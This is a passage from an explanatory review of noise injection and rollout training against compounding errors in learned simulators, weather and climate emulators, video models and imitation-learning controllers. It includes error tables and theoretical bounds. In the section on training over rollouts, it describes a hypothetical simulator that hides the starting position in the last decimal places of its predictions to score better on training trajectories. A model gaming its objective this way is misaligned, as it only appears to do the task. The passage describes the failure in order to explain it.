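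Other recent experiments disagree about whether noise must make single steps worse. *MeshTok* (2026) tests it on a transformer that predicts physical fields:

| Noise σ | Error after 1 step | Error after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.125 | 3.315 |
| 0.001 | 1.125 | 3.478 |
| 0.01 | 0.972 | 2.261 |
| 0.02 | 1.496 | 3.504 |

At σ = 0.01, the two errors fell by 14% and 32%, probably because the noise also reduced overfitting, as it did in the image classifiers, and this gain outweighed the shrinkage. Doubling the noise made both errors higher than they were without noise.

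In *Geometric and Physical Constraints Synergistically Enhance Neural PDE Surrogates* (2025), by contrast, training with noise reduced a shallow-water simulator's error on very long rollouts, but the best model trained without it was more accurate for the first 25 simulated hours. The right amount of noise therefore depends on how long the forecast needs to be.

### Weather, climate and video

AI weather models outperform numerical solvers on standard measures for forecasts of up to 15 days, but many become unrealistic when they run for longer. Climate emulators are much more robust, regardless of their architecture. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) investigates whether the difference comes from climate emulators' usually coarser resolution in space and time. The emulator in *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) remained stable for 1,000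 simulated years, and the average amount of water in its atmosphere drifted by less than 0.2%. According to *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (2026), such long runs are easier when the statistics of the system stay constant, and every emulator can be expected to diverge eventually on sufficiently hard problems.

A model's design can guarantee stability, which noise doesn't. *Stable probabilistic emulation of partially observed dynamical systems* (2026) proves stability for an emulator whose steps tend to bring the state back whenever it strays too far, but also warns that a stable model isn't necessarily realistic. For example, the two-multiplier model with m_x = 0.990 and m_y = 0 is stable, but the influence of its initial state gradually fades.

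Video models can avoid some of this loss by taking the noise level as an extra input. In the linear example, a model given σ can use a tangential multiplier of 0.990 for a noisy history and 1 for a clean one. Diffusion Forcing, a training method from 2024, adds a different amount of noise to each frame and gives the network each frame's noise level. When the network generates a long video, treating the frames already generated as slightly noisy can keep generation stable.

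*Beyond Resolution* (2026) adapts the idea to regional climate maps, but without giving the network the noise level as input. Each new map depends on a noisy version of the previous one. Adding more noise when the model is used hides more of the previous prediction, including its errors, but also weakens the continuity between maps.

This kind of noise reduces drift in videos but doesn't eliminate it. *BAgger* (2025) reports that models trained with Diffusion Forcing still accumulate errors. Unlike random noise, which varies across frames and pixels, a model's own mistakes can be consistent. For example, a face may change slightly in the same way with every frame.

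### Noise while an expert acts

For a controller, adding noise to the input while keeping the label can be the wrong choice. Suppose a car's distance from the middle of the lane is y, which grows by a factor of 1.1 per step without steering. An expert driver steers by −0.6y, which reduces the factor to 0.5. In perfect demonstrations, y and the steering are always zero, so they don't show how the expert would correct an error. Adding noise to the recorded values of y while keeping the label "no steering" trains the controller to ignore its position. Its output is then completely stable, but any deviation from the middle of the lane keeps growing by a factor of 1.1 per step until the car leaves the road.

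The remedy is to disturb the car while the expert is driving. The expert steers back from positions the car has actually reached, and these corrections become the labels. The controller learns the response −0.6y, and errors halve at every step. There is no conflict, because each label is what the expert did in the recorded situation.

Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, developed this method and adjusted the noise to match the errors of the trained controller. *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021) gives the reasoning behind the adjustment. Over T steps, the mismatch between training and use is at most

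T √(½ KL),

where KL measures how much the learned controller's trajectories differ from those of the disturbed expert. Well-chosen noise makes the two more alike. When a real robot learned to grasp objects in clutter from human demonstrations, DART performed 62% better on average than plain imitation.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove when such noise prevents compounding. They start from an earlier result that for some systems, errors grow exponentially with T whatever the learning algorithm, as long as it sees only undisturbed demonstrations. In their own method, the system executes the expert's action plus a random push of size up to σ, but the recorded label is the action without the push. Half of the demonstrations contain pushes and half are clean. The total squared error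 of the resulting trajectory is then at most proportional to

(T/σ²) × squared error on the demonstrations.

The growth with T is now linear instead of exponential. The theorem requires that the expert can recover from small disturbances, that the system and both controllers respond smoothly, and that σ stays below a limit set by this smoothness.

Equal pushes in all action directions are sufficient because a controller's mistakes also affect the system through its actions. The pushes therefore explore the directions in which mistakes grow fastest more than any others. The clean half of the demonstrations matters too, because in a nonlinear system the pushes shift the average trajectory, and noisy demonstrations alone can leave an error of order σ⁴ that only an extremely large dataset could remove.

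In simulations of a running robot, large pushes with clean labels improved performance, but recording the pushed actions as labels was catastrophic. With enough noisy demonstrations, the exact proportion of clean ones mattered little. The theory assumes that the expert's action depends only on the current state. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* warns that if the expert also follows a plan that the state doesn't reveal, the pushes can obscure that plan in the recordings.

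### Training on the model's own rollouts

The main alternative to adding noise is to train a model on the errors it actually makes. In imitation learning, the standard method is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learned controller acts, an expert labels the situations it reaches, and training repeats on the enlarged dataset. The disturbances are realistic because the controller itself produces them, but the method requires an expert to remain available and lets a poor controller act. On a simulated humanoid, Laskey and colleagues found that the controllers DAgger ran during training earned 80% less reward than the expert. DART reduced the expert's own reward by only 5% and needed as little as a third of DAgger's computing time. Zhang and colleagues matched the performance of both methods using noise of a fixed size and a single round of data collection.

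For simulators, the equivalent is to train over several steps at once, feeding the model its own predictions. Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues consider this more computationally demanding than adding noise, and in their experience it may generalise less well to longer rollouts. They also describe how training on whole trajectories could go wrong, using the example of a pendulum that always starts from rest. An imperfect simulator could encode the starting position in the last decimal places of its predictions and stop the pendulum whenever it returns there. This would improve its score on the training trajectories but fail for a pendulum that starts with a push. *Small Models, Strong Priors* found that fine-tuning on rollouts reduced the rollout error within the training horizon but made single-step predictions less accurate.

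Labels are also a problem if a simulator has drifted, because the recorded next state belongs to a different trajectory. In a chaotic system the two trajectories soon have little in common, so training on long rollouts requires corrections that no accurate model could make.

The two remedies also cover different errors. In the two-multiplier example, a rollout that starts at y = 0 stays there, so training on it never changes m_y. Any later outside disturbance to y still grows 117-fold in 50 steps. Training with noise would have removed that weakness. But *Stable by Construction* (2026) concludes that noise encourages stability only in the regions and directions it reaches, and a model's own errors may take the model elsewhere. BAgger therefore adapts DAgger to video models. *End-to-End Training for Autoregressive Video Diffusion via Self-Resampling* (2025) combines features of both remedies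 by training on earlier frames that contain simulated model errors.
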